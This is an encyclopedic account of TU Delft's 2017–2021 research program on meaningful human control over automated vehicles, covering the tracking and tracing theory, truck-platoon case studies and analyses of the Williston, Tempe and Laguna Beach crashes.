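# The Delft research program on meaningful human control over automated driving, 2017 to 2021, and what followed from it

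## Where the program came from and what it set out to do (2015–2017)

Meaningful human control is a relation between people and an automated system in which the system responds to human reasons and people remain responsible for what it does, even when nobody is steering. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Between 2017 and 2021, a team of philosophers, traffic engineers and behavioural scientists at Delft University of Technology worked out what the idea could mean for cars, trucks and small driverless shuttles, with funding from the Dutch research council NWO. The team wanted to know who controls a vehicle that partly or wholly drives itself, and who is responsible when it hurts somebody.

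### Automation levels and the responsibility gap

Engineers classify driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The scale runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself wherever a person could. Up to level 2, the person in the driver's seat still counts as the driver. A level 2 car, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, keeps its lane and its distance on the motorway while the driver watches the road and corrects it. At level 3, the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. For example, a level 3 car might drive itself through a motorway traffic jam while the driver answers e-mail, then sound an alert as the jam clears. A level 4 vehicle doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the road types, weather and speeds its makers designed the automation for. A driverless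 taxi that serves one mapped district of a city is at level 4.

The scale classifies tasks but does not establish whether people can do the ones it leaves to them. At level 2, the person in the driver's seat is the driver by definition, regardless of what they can manage after half an hour with nothing to do. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) note in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, the team's synthesis of its results, that up to level 3 this person needs skills in working with automation that current driving courses do not teach.

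There was also a worry about responsibility, which predates automated cars. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the ordinary practice of holding a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. This is fair, he argued, because they can foresee the machine's behaviour and so control it. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator answers for the result, but if it fails to stop when the operator applies the brake, the operator has an excuse. When a machine learns, for instance through neural networks or genetic algorithms, neither maker nor operator can in principle predict what it will do later. Matthias concluded that nobody can then fairly be blamed. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that "cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

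On a strict reading, this argument applies only to machines that learn. Other writers have since attributed the responsibility gap to the opacity and complexity of AI systems more generally, and some deny that the gap is real, important or new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divided it into four kinds. The broader version matters more for road traffic, because a driver whom the car alerts two seconds before a collision has too little time to prevent it, whether or not the software learns. The Delft team therefore used "responsibility gap" for any case in which it is unclear who should have prevented a harm and who is responsible for it.

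### From weapons to cars

The remedy, meaningful human control, came from arms control. In March 2012 Article 36, a British organisation concerned with harm from weapons, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. A year later its *Killer Robots* (2013) made the ban part of a wider demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) explained that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

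The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on before anyone had defined it. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned that people were dropping the words "individual attacks", so the phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. When experts met in Geneva in April 2016 for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, they could consult a memorandum from Human Rights Watch and IHRC, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), and a background paper by Moyes, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still found no theory in any of this. Lists of key elements did not tell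 lawmakers which rules to write or engineers what to build.

By then, Santoni de Sio had already applied the phrase to road traffic in *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), a white paper requested by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority. The paper drew on meetings where people from the car industry, road management, the law and insurance discussed the ethics of self-driving vehicles, as reported by the Dutch transport network Connekt (2016). Santoni de Sio granted that nobody designs cars to kill, but because cars do kill by accident, he thought two objections to autonomous weapons also applied to self-driving cars. The first is that it may be wrong to give a machine full control over a potentially lethal activity, at least while it cannot reproduce the subtler parts of human moral thinking. The second is that there may be nobody to blame if the machine behaves recklessly.

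"Individual attacks" have no obvious counterpart in driving. An attack is a distinct event that a commander can order or refuse, but driving is a stream of small corrections, few of which anyone would call a decision. This again raises UNIDIR's question of what the control is over. Santoni de Sio answered it by widening the object of control to the vehicle together with its technical infrastructure and its social and legal institutions. Because no one can control all of that directly, he borrowed the philosopher Andy Clark's notion of "ecological control", a top-level control that leaves most of the detail to other parts, much as someone walking to the shop leaves the individual steps to habit. On this view, a person can control what an automated car does if the car belongs to a larger system whose general functioning follows that person's moral and practical reasons.

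He then compared three designs. He used "partial automation" for cars that people can drive by hand or switch to an automated mode, whereas SAE uses the term only for level 2. He thought this design safe when the driving is clearly divided, with the automation driving on well-mapped, well-marked motorways and the human driving everywhere else. The driver is then responsible for the stretches driven by hand, and the designers of the vehicle and road are responsible for the rest. He saw problems when the two share the driving and the human stands by for emergencies. People may trust the car too much and fail to step in, or trust it too little and take over when they shouldn't. Even a driver who is willing to take over may get control too late to understand the situation.

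The next design was the "pod", a slow shuttle with no driver on board, such as the WEpods then on trial in the Netherlands. A human would supervise it, possibly remotely. Santoni de Sio expected trained staff in a control room to work without time pressure or emotion. He offered no evidence for this, and it looks optimistic, because a supervisor who must rescue a pod in mixed traffic has no more time than a driver would. He did not rule out meaningful human control under Google's plan to remove the driver altogether, but thought it very hard to achieve. He objected above all to letting such cars learn from their mistakes on public roads, which he compared to putting life-saving medicines on the market by trial and error. He preferred special test zones like those several Japanese cities had set up.

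He advised Rijkswaterstaat to begin with partial and supervised automation and move up gradually, keeping the vehicles under meaningful human control throughout. He set aside the popular puzzles about whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable, because they assume a future that designers and governments could still decide against. He saw a dilemma over liability. Fault-based rules would leave some victims without compensation when no one could have foreseen a malfunction, while strict liability might discourage innovation. One possible solution, which he took from legal scholars, was a fund modelled on the *peculium*, the limited sum a Roman master set aside for a slave's business dealings.

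While Santoni de Sio was writing, a Tesla driver in Florida died in a crash with the car's steering and cruise-control assistance switched on. He added an appendix saying that the accident confirmed the soundness of his approach. That claims too much, because the investigation was still open, he declined to judge the cause, and he said the lesson would be the same whether the cause was a technical fault or the driver's misuse. The crash did show that the difficulties of sharing control were no longer hypothetical.

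### Tracking and tracing

The theory promised in the white paper appeared in February 2018, in a paper by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven that the white paper had cited as a manuscript. They based it on 1998 work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on what makes a person responsible for an everyday action. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they hold that people can be responsible for actions that also have ordinary causal explanations. This matters for machines because, if responsibility required a special human power outside causation, one might think that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility.

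Fischer and Ravizza's answer is "guidance control", which has two parts. First, the mechanism that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of situations a strong reason to act otherwise would lead the person to act otherwise. Someone with agoraphobia fails this test if they cannot go outside to help a person in the street, even though they see the need and know that helping is right. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. This requires people to see, on proper evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. A victim of brainwashing does not meet this condition. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter does, and is responsible for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

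The new step was to extend this mechanism beyond one person's mind. If someone acts through software, sensors and other people, all of these belong to the mechanism, and one can ask whether the whole responds to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza asked of a mind. This responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires a system under meaningful human control to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of hardware and software lie between a person and the effects.

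For the test of responsiveness Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's account a person S knows a proposition P when four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. S believes that P.
3. If P were false, S would not believe it.
4. If P were true, S would believe it.

The last two conditions concern situations other than the actual one, and they rule out being right only by luck. Applied to a machine, they require that the system would register the difference if the morally relevant facts were different, and that its behaviour would change accordingly if the relevant people's reasons were different.

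A good record is therefore not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by relying on the snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, a car may never have hit a cyclist because of good software or because of a lack of cyclists on its routes, and we cannot tell which from the mileage alone. They say only that the response must meet a reasonable threshold of reliability for a given purpose, and they give no figure.

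Ownership becomes the tracing condition. Somewhere in the design history or the use of the system there must be at least one person who meets two requirements:

- (a) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- (b) The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects and of the role they occupy.

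The same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but no one person has all of it, so a responsibility gap remains. The example applies to automated driving with little other change if engineers replace the programmers and car buyers replace the commanders.

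Being "in a position to understand" is a modest demand that a clear manual might satisfy, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition more strictly. They want people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, and they doubt that commanders who do not feel the machine's actions to be their own can meet it. A driver who has never opened the manual in the glove box would meet the condition as worded but not as they apply it.

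An ordinary hand-driven car meets both conditions. When a child steps off the kerb, the driver brakes and the car slows down. Without the child, the car would have kept its speed, and if the driver had wanted to stop for a friend, it would have stopped. Driver and car together track the driver's reasons and, as long as the driver follows the traffic rules, the lawmaker's too. Tracing also holds, because the driver knows roughly how far a car travels before it stops on a wet road and knows whom people will blame. If the driver is drunk and the car doesn't slow for the child, tracking fails, but responsibility leads back to the driver's earlier choice to drink before driving. If someone else had drugged the driver's tea or tampered with the brakes, responsibility would lead back to that person instead.

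This notion is stricter than operational control, the direct handling of steering, brakes and accelerator, because a hand on the wheel is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that control fails when a person has too little information or too few options to affect the outcome, lacks the psychological capacity to respond, or misunderstands what the system can do. What a person knows can determine whether control fails, even when the hardware is the same. They imagine a cockpit fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high. A crew who know about the error can still use the gauge, but it misleads a new crew who have not been told.

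The notion is also looser, because neither condition requires a driver or a hand on the wheel. The system may track the reasons of designers, programmers or lawmakers, and its behaviour may trace back to someone who works in an office. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if road planners give it a separate lane where it never meets them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out that the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic, by contrast, treat control as one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly.

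The definition does not say whose reasons count. If a driver in a hurry wants to do 130 where the limit is 100, a car that holds to 100 tracks the lawmaker's reasons but not the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with the traffic rules and sometimes with the unwritten conventions of the road, and probably against a driver's private reading of either, but they treat this as a moral judgement that people must make case by case. Two observers could therefore agree on the definition and on every fact about a car and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control. Such control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it, and so does a driver who deliberately runs someone down with a car. This is a sensible result for a theory of responsibility, because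 these are the people we most want to hold responsible.

In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed tracking and tracing as necessary conditions for meaningful human control, without claiming that they were sufficient. The 2022 synthesis makes the stronger claim that an automated driving system is under meaningful human control if both conditions hold, but gives no separate argument for it.

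### The project

NWO funded the work under project number MVI.16.044. MVI stands for *Maatschappelijk Verantwoord Innoveren* (socially responsible innovation), which NWO (2020) describes as its approach to research on the ethical and societal aspects of innovation. This approach suited the Delft philosophers, who held that ethics should be turned into design requirements for engineers while the design can still change.

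*Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2018) introduced the project at an NWO conference. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci were the project's philosophers. The other four members worked in the faculty of civil engineering: Simeon Calvert and Bart van Arem on traffic, Marjan Hagenzieker on road safety and Daniël Heikoop on driver behaviour. Van den Hoven, who first conceived the approach, was not one of the six.

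Their starting definitions differed. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2018), in a conference paper with the same title, took three elements from the weapons debate: operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough about the context and lawfulness of an action, and are properly trained. All three concern the person at the controls, whereas tracking and tracing are conditions on the entire system that a vehicle could satisfy with nobody at the controls.

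According to TU Delft's *Meaningful Human Control over automated driving systems*, the team chose three cases. Dual-mode vehicles and remotely supervised pods came from the white paper. The team added truck platoons, in which a line of trucks follows a lead truck at very short distances using radio links and automation. The cases raise different problems. In a dual-mode car, control passes back and forth between a driver and software. With a pod, the responsible human may be miles away. In a platoon, several drivers sit in vehicles whose movements depend on the truck in front.

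An early list of partners appears in a vacancy notice, SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute. It includes:

- the vehicle authority RDW, the driver licensing body CBR, Rijkswaterstaat and the infrastructure ministry;
- Toyota, DAF Trucks and the transport operator Transdev;
- the engineering consultancy Royal HaskoningDHV, the law firm Langerak van Roest and the AMS Institute.

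By May 2019, the list in TU Delft's *Who is in control of self-driving cars?* (2019) had gained the insurers Achmea and Nationale Nederlanden and the motorists' association ANWB, and it no longer named a vehicle maker. Vehicle makers may still have been involved, since the 2022 synthesis thanks car manufacturers for their collaboration.

Calvert and colleagues promised manufacturers and road operators findings to apply in design, policy-makers material for regulation, lawyers and insurers ideas for liability schemes, and licensing bodies data for new procedures. The team planned to assemble a small set of shared concepts first, then test the framework in experiments and with prototype vehicles. In TU Delft's *The responsibility gap with self-driving cars*, Santoni de Sio expected results in 2020 and hoped that the definition would also be useful in healthcare and finance. The prototype tests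 were the weak point of the plan, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the framework mostly in desk research and simulations, with limited feedback from real roads.

According to TU Delft, the working hypothesis was that more automation does not necessarily mean less human control, but does require a new understanding of the human role. Part of this follows from the definitions. If control means tracking and tracing, and neither condition requires a driver, then a driverless vehicle under human control is possible, and no experiment could show otherwise. Someone who thinks control means being able to steer will reply that the team is no longer talking about control. Evidence could show whether real vehicles respond to the reasons of the right people, and whether real drivers, supervisors and engineers understand enough to carry the responsibility they have under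 the theory.

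## The first case: who controls a truck platoon (2018–2021)

The team first applied tracking and tracing in detail to truck platoons. In a platoon, several people sit at steering wheels, but only one decides where the trucks go. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues asked which of these people controls what, and who should answer for it when the trucks end up in the wrong place.

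### How a platoon works

A truck driver on the motorway comes up behind a line of trucks and sends a request to join. If the lead driver accepts, automation takes over the joining truck's steering, braking and accelerating and closes the distance to the truck ahead. The lead truck transmits its speed and acceleration by radio, so the trucks behind can brake at almost the same moment and drive much closer together than human drivers safely could. Driving in the slipstream cuts air drag and saves fuel, which was expected to be the main financial benefit of platooning.

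Engineers give the distance between trucks as the time between one truck passing a point and the next one reaching it. Calvert and colleagues used a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h. The following driver may let go of the wheel and pedals but must keep monitoring, because the systems of the time reached SAE level 2 at most. The driver has little to monitor, however, because the truck in front blocks almost the whole view of the road.

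In a truck platoon, the lead driver's actions also move the trucks behind, so the usual assumption that each vehicle has one driver who operates it no longer holds. Each following driver sits behind a working steering wheel while software carries out the lead driver's decisions. To stay in operational control, every driver would have to give full attention to their own truck for the entire trip, with almost nothing to do or see.

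Calvert and colleagues used three figures to show that following drivers cannot do this job in an emergency. The gap of 0.3 seconds is too short for a human to react. Drivers may need up to 20 seconds to regain full awareness of the traffic around them, and preparing to take over can take more than 30 seconds. They concluded that sudden evasive action should be up to the lead driver, and that a following driver should arguably not be responsible for the truck's physical movement while the platoon is running.

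The two longer figures are less well supported than the first. The 20-second figure comes from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they marked the surrounding cars' positions on a plan of the road and indicated the cars' relative speeds. Their placement of the cars improved little with clips longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Nobody in this experiment took over a vehicle, and a driver can brake sensibly without knowing the speed of every car nearby.

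Calvert and colleagues cite a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton for the 30 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the 26 drivers in that study took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The figure may instead come from the shortest interval between the simulator's takeover requests, which was 30 seconds according to the university's summary.

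Most takeovers are much quicker. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report an analysis of 520 takeover cases. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, though some drivers need far longer than the average. Even 2.72 seconds is nine times the gap between the trucks, so the argument about emergencies does not depend on the doubtful figures.

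### The Rotterdam exit

Calvert and colleagues based their main argument on a fictional case that involves no emergency. John leads a highly automated platoon that has to deliver cargo from Eindhoven to Europort, part of the port of Rotterdam. He has had bad experiences with the signposted exit, so he decides to take the next one. He tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face.

As the platoon fails to turn off, a few of the following drivers realise what is happening, grab the steering wheel and take the correct exit. The others notice nothing, and their trucks follow John's. The remaining trucks end up stuck in a provincial town, trying to manoeuvre. Mr. Bos, the head of the company, fires all the drivers who did not reach Europort on time, saying only, "I'm not paying you to sleep."

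Mr. Bos thinks of control as operational control. He blames every driver who arrived late, because each had a working steering wheel and could have taken the exit by turning it. Calvert and colleagues object that he ignores how supervising an automated truck affects a person's attention. He also blames the drivers who were carried along as much as the man who led them astray, which conflicts with the common intuition that a leader bears more responsibility than a follower.

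To explain the difference between John and the others, they borrowed a distinction from the philosophy of action. Proximal reasons are intentions that directly accompany an action, such as the intention to brake or to steer right. Distal reasons are more general plans, usually formed well before acting, such as the plan to deliver a cargo in Rotterdam on time. (The team later extended this pair into a continuous scale of reasons with many agents.) A vehicle under operational control has to respond to its driver's proximal reasons. Meaningful human control also requires it to respond to the relevant distal reasons.

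John meets both conditions. The platoon responds to his intention to drive straight on and to his plan to avoid the exit. It fails to get his cargo to Europort only because the plan was bad. Calvert and colleagues assume that he also meets the tracing condition. He only needs to understand that his truck sets the route for the others, and as a trained professional he knows that people will hold him responsible for it. He is therefore in meaningful control of the platoon and, other things being equal, responsible for where it went.

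The drivers who stayed behind John had no such control. Their trucks would have responded at once to a turn of the wheel, and so to their proximal reasons. But these drivers also planned to reach Rotterdam by the correct exit, and the trucks responded to John's plan instead of theirs, as the designers intended. Calvert and colleagues conclude that, insofar as responsibility requires control, these drivers may not be fully responsible for the direction their trucks took, and that Mr. Bos was wrong to treat them like John.

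Calvert and colleagues hold that even the drivers who left the platoon in time lacked meaningful control of their trucks. These drivers wanted to go to Rotterdam, steered accordingly and arrived, but they were, in a way, lucky. If they had not noticed the exit, their trucks would have gone on against their plans, as their colleagues' trucks did. One good result does not show that a driver had control, just as one correct answer did not show that the image classifier could recognise wolves without snow.

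This argument also applies to ordinary trucks. A driver alone on the motorway who overlooks an exit drives past it against their own plan, and the truck does nothing to stop them. If that is enough to deny control, hardly anyone who drives by hand has it. Calvert and colleagues could reply that an ordinary truck does not follow someone else's plan, whereas these trucks followed John's. That is a good reason to blame John more than the others, but it does not mean the drivers who left were merely lucky. They noticed the exit because they were doing the monitoring the system required, which looks more like competence.

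The more convincing difference is that a platoon makes it harder for people to notice such things and act on them. This concerns drivers' abilities, so it has more to do with tracing than with tracking. It also supports part of Mr. Bos's case. Motorway exits are signposted well in advance, so the short gap between the trucks doesn't excuse a driver who missed one, although hours spent behind a trailer might.

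### Following the leader on condition

Calvert and colleagues advise designers to make as many relevant reasons as possible available to each part of the system, and to make each part respond to as many of them as possible. On the way to Rotterdam, John's plan was not available to the other drivers because he hid it, and the trucks did not respond to where their own drivers wanted to go.

They suggest that a truck should follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver, and otherwise act on its own driver's reasons. Under this rule, all the following trucks would have left the motorway at the correct exit by themselves, whether or not their drivers were paying attention.

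More automation can therefore increase meaningful human control, a result the authors call somewhat paradoxical. A truck that can leave a platoon and take an exit by itself needs more automation than one that copies the truck ahead, but it also does more of what its driver wants. The gain depends on what the added automation responds to, so an equally advanced truck that followed only John's plan would leave the other drivers no better off.

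The advice also covers what information the drivers need. The lead driver needs to know how each truck is functioning and what the other drivers are doing and intend to do. Otherwise the lead driver cannot warn them in time and may hand control back to someone who isn't ready. The following drivers need to know the state of the platoon, especially before they have to drive manually again.

Calvert and colleagues offer only the compatibility rule for cases where relevant reasons conflict. The rule is limited because it favours a truck's own driver in any disagreement, regardless of who is right. Suppose that John skips the exit because he has just heard that a crash is blocking it. The other trucks would register a conflict with their drivers' planned route, leave the platoon and join the queue behind the crash.

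Braking is harder still. If John brakes for a stationary car and the driver behind him, who cannot see it, wants to keep up speed, the rule taken literally would stop the second truck from copying John just when it most needs to. One could answer that the second driver would also want to brake if they could see the car. But a truck that responds to what its driver would want with better information is different from one that responds to what its driver wants now, and much harder to specify.

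Other people have relevant reasons as well. Mr. Bos wants his cargo on time, the road authority may want heavy trucks to stay out of small towns, and motorists joining from a slip road want a gap between the trucks. When a truck can satisfy only one of these reasons, aiming to respond to as many as possible doesn't settle which one to choose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had left the question of whose reasons count to moral judgement in each case. In a platoon, somebody has to make much of that judgement at the design stage, because there is no time for it on the road.

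A more workable version would separate the decisions. The lead truck would determine speed and braking while the trucks are linked, and each driver's route would determine when their truck leaves, after a warning and with a wider gap. This deals with the braking case, but it deals with the blocked exit only if John can tell the others what he knows. The advice about sharing plans may therefore be more useful than the rule.

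### The 2021 follow-up

Three years later Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2021), in *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons*, examined the same technology agent by agent. They began with the vehicle and its operational design domain. No description of this domain can cover every circumstance, so a truck may leave it without detecting the change. A truck can also "flicker" in and out of its domain, for instance where road workers have not yet repainted all the lane markings. An immediate handover may not give the driver enough time to take control, and an emergency stop may be excessive if the markings resume a little further on. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues therefore want a fallback procedure that keeps the truck driving safely outside its domain.

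The lead driver may have to supervise the whole platoon as well as one truck, which calls for special training, like that of airline pilots who work with an autopilot. A display with information about the platoon can help but also distract. Following drivers have the same problems, and they can also barely see the road, have little influence on what the platoon does and may not know what they are liable for. The authors also mention people outside the trucks who influence routes, speeds and lane use, such as logistics planners, road authorities and traffic controllers, but say little about how these people would exercise control in practice.

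They then tested this analysis on two hypothetical cases. In one, three trucks are driving in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway towards roadworks that close the lane. The lead driver sees the roadworks but expects the truck to change lanes by itself. (The description is slightly inconsistent, as it also says this driver is steering from the start.) A few tens of metres before the roadworks, the driver loses confidence and swerves into the left lane. The swerve is too sharp for the second truck's automation to handle, and its driver gets a request to take over immediately. The second truck is travelling at 20 metres per second and is about 30 metres from the roadworks, so its driver has 1.5 seconds to respond. The truck crashes into the roadworks, and the third truck follows it.

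A simulator experiment suggests that 1.5 seconds is too short even for an attentive professional. Wilschut et al. (2019) asked 22 truck drivers to take back control of a platooning truck in non-critical situations. Calvert and colleagues report that drivers who had been monitoring the system needed 2 to 3 seconds on average, and that the others needed more than 5. They took more than 10 additional seconds to become fully engaged in driving. The 2021 paper gives 6 to 20 seconds for a handover and no longer mentions 30.

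Calvert and colleagues judge that the platoon in the roadworks case largely met the tracking condition, because it was on its route and still responded to people's main intentions, and the emergency manoeuvre lay outside its design domain. They argue that the failure was in tracing. The lead driver misunderstood the automation, the following drivers monitored correctly but could not act in time, and the designers had not designed the trucks for this situation. Some part of the system had operational control at every moment, but meaningful human control was missing. It had already been missing before the crash, when nobody had reason to notice.

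Calvert and colleagues judge tracking too generously. Everybody involved had a strong reason to keep the trucks out of the roadworks, and two of the trucks did not respond to it. The limits of the design domain explain why tracking failed, but it still failed. They also dismiss the designers too quickly, since a designer can satisfy the tracing condition just as a driver can. Engineers who let a truck hand over control 1.5 seconds before a collision are in a good position to know that no driver can react in that time, so responsibility may well lead back to them. Calvert and colleagues ask mainly who could have acted at that moment, which brings tracing close to the operational control that the theory was meant to go beyond.

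The other case is a milder version of the Rotterdam story. Five trucks are following a planned route to a seaport, and there is some confusion about recent road closures. The lead driver decides on the spot to take an earlier exit, hoping to avoid them. Some of the following drivers take back the wheel, stay on the motorway and arrive on time. The others follow the leader and get stranded in a suburb, and an angry operations manager blames everyone who was late.

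As in 2018, Calvert and colleagues conclude that the following drivers were not meaningfully in control of their own trucks. They also accept, within limits, that a platoon may favour the leader's plans if its designers deliberately choose this. They raise a new safety concern, that an unexpected turn could cause an accident if some drivers resist it and others do not.

The authors do not repeat the compatibility rule. They now recommend that the drivers' values, intentions and skills match as closely as possible. That would prevent some conflicts, but the drivers bound for the seaport went separate ways even though they had a planned route, and the authors do not specify what the trucks should do at that point. They also write that "one has to wonder whether truck platooning is in any way trackable". They are firmer on liability, arguing that it may often be unreasonable to hold a driver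 liable merely because the rules name that person as the driver, especially where there are obvious gaps in control.

Economic pressure may lead fleet owners to remove the drivers from the following trucks. The European project ENSEMBLE, from which Calvert and colleagues took their categories of platoon, demonstrated platoons with a driver in every truck and a gap of at least 1.5 seconds between trucks. According to *ENabling SafE Multi-Brand pLatooning for Europe*, on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, this version saved no fuel, and fleet owners would profit directly only from platoons with driverless followers, which European laws did not yet allow. Platoons have since come into regular commercial use only on a small scale, notably in China. The company KargoBot runs convoys there in which autonomous trucks follow one truck with a driver, according to China Daily's *Experts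 eye future of autonomous trunking logistics* (2025).

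## Three crashes and the gap in control (2019–2020)

The platoon papers used hypothetical drivers and crashes. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied tracking and tracing to three real crashes: a Tesla that drove under a truck in Florida, an Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California. They concluded that nobody had meaningful control of any of the vehicles. They blamed a "gap in control", in which the vehicle cannot handle a situation and the person who is supposed to step in cannot do so.

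Calvert and colleagues took their facts from a regulator's summary, a preliminary investigation report and press accounts. Readers can now check the facts of the Florida and Arizona crashes against final reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The Florida report had been out since September 2017, but they do not cite it.

### What happened

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of an oncoming Tesla Model S. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. Santoni de Sio had discussed this crash in the appendix to his white paper. Tesla's Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, and the car neither warned the driver nor braked. Calvert and colleagues attribute this failure to an impaired sensor in one passage,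 but write in another that the system was working as designed. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), supports the second explanation, because Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path.

The owner's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps. This road had ordinary junctions, yet the software let drivers use Autopilot there at up to 90 mph. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and followed six of these with a chime. The driver's last action was to set the speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. He never braked or steered away, although the two drivers may have had up to 10.4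 seconds to see each other.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on the automation. It also said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long. Calvert and colleagues list the car driver's state as unknown and leave the truck driver out of their analysis.

The Arizona crash happened in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Calvert and colleagues write that the system detected her six seconds before the collision but dismissed her as an anomaly. According to data in the final NTSB report, the software tracked her until the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian.

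| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the Volvo's path | No change of plan |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No change of plan |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | No change of plan |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | No change of plan |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the Volvo's lane | A plan to steer around it |
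| 1.2 | A bicycle directly in the Volvo's path | Too late to steer around it; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same bicycle, still in the path | An alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to anticipate jaywalkers, although its vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had encountered people crossing between junctions. Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning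 and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Instead, she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving. She looked up about one second before the impact. Calvert and colleagues state that she braked less than a second before the collision, but according to the NTSB, she braked 0.7 seconds after it.

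The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named the actual operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked how the remaining operator behaved, although it had the means.

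Far less is known about the third crash. On 29 May 2018, a Tesla hit an empty police car parked in Laguna Beach, California, and its driver suffered minor injuries. The driver told police that Autopilot was on, which Tesla could not immediately confirm, according to Autoblog (2018). The Weather Network's *Tesla in autopilot mode crashes into police car* (2018) quotes Tesla as saying that the car continuously reminds drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay in control. Drivers also had to accept a notice limiting Autopilot to highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, according to FenderBender's *Tesla in Autopilot Crashes into Police Cruiser* (2018). Calvert and colleagues could not establish what the driver did or why the car failed to stop, though they mention unclear road markings as an unconfirmed possibility.

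### The argument

From these crashes Calvert and colleagues reason as follows:

1. A vehicle that is about to hit something should brake or swerve, for moral, social and legal reasons. None of the three did so adequately, so they failed the tracking condition.
2. People whose only task is to monitor become less aware of the situation and react late. The drivers could not do what the system required of them, and so did not properly appreciate its abilities or their own. They therefore failed the first half of tracing, although they should have known that others might blame them.
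3. The makers knew the limits of their systems, since they told drivers to keep watching. But many companies use disclaimers to shield themselves from legal and moral consequences, which suggests that they do not fully see themselves as responsible. They therefore failed the second half of tracing.
4. Nobody else was in a position to satisfy both halves, so nobody had meaningful control.

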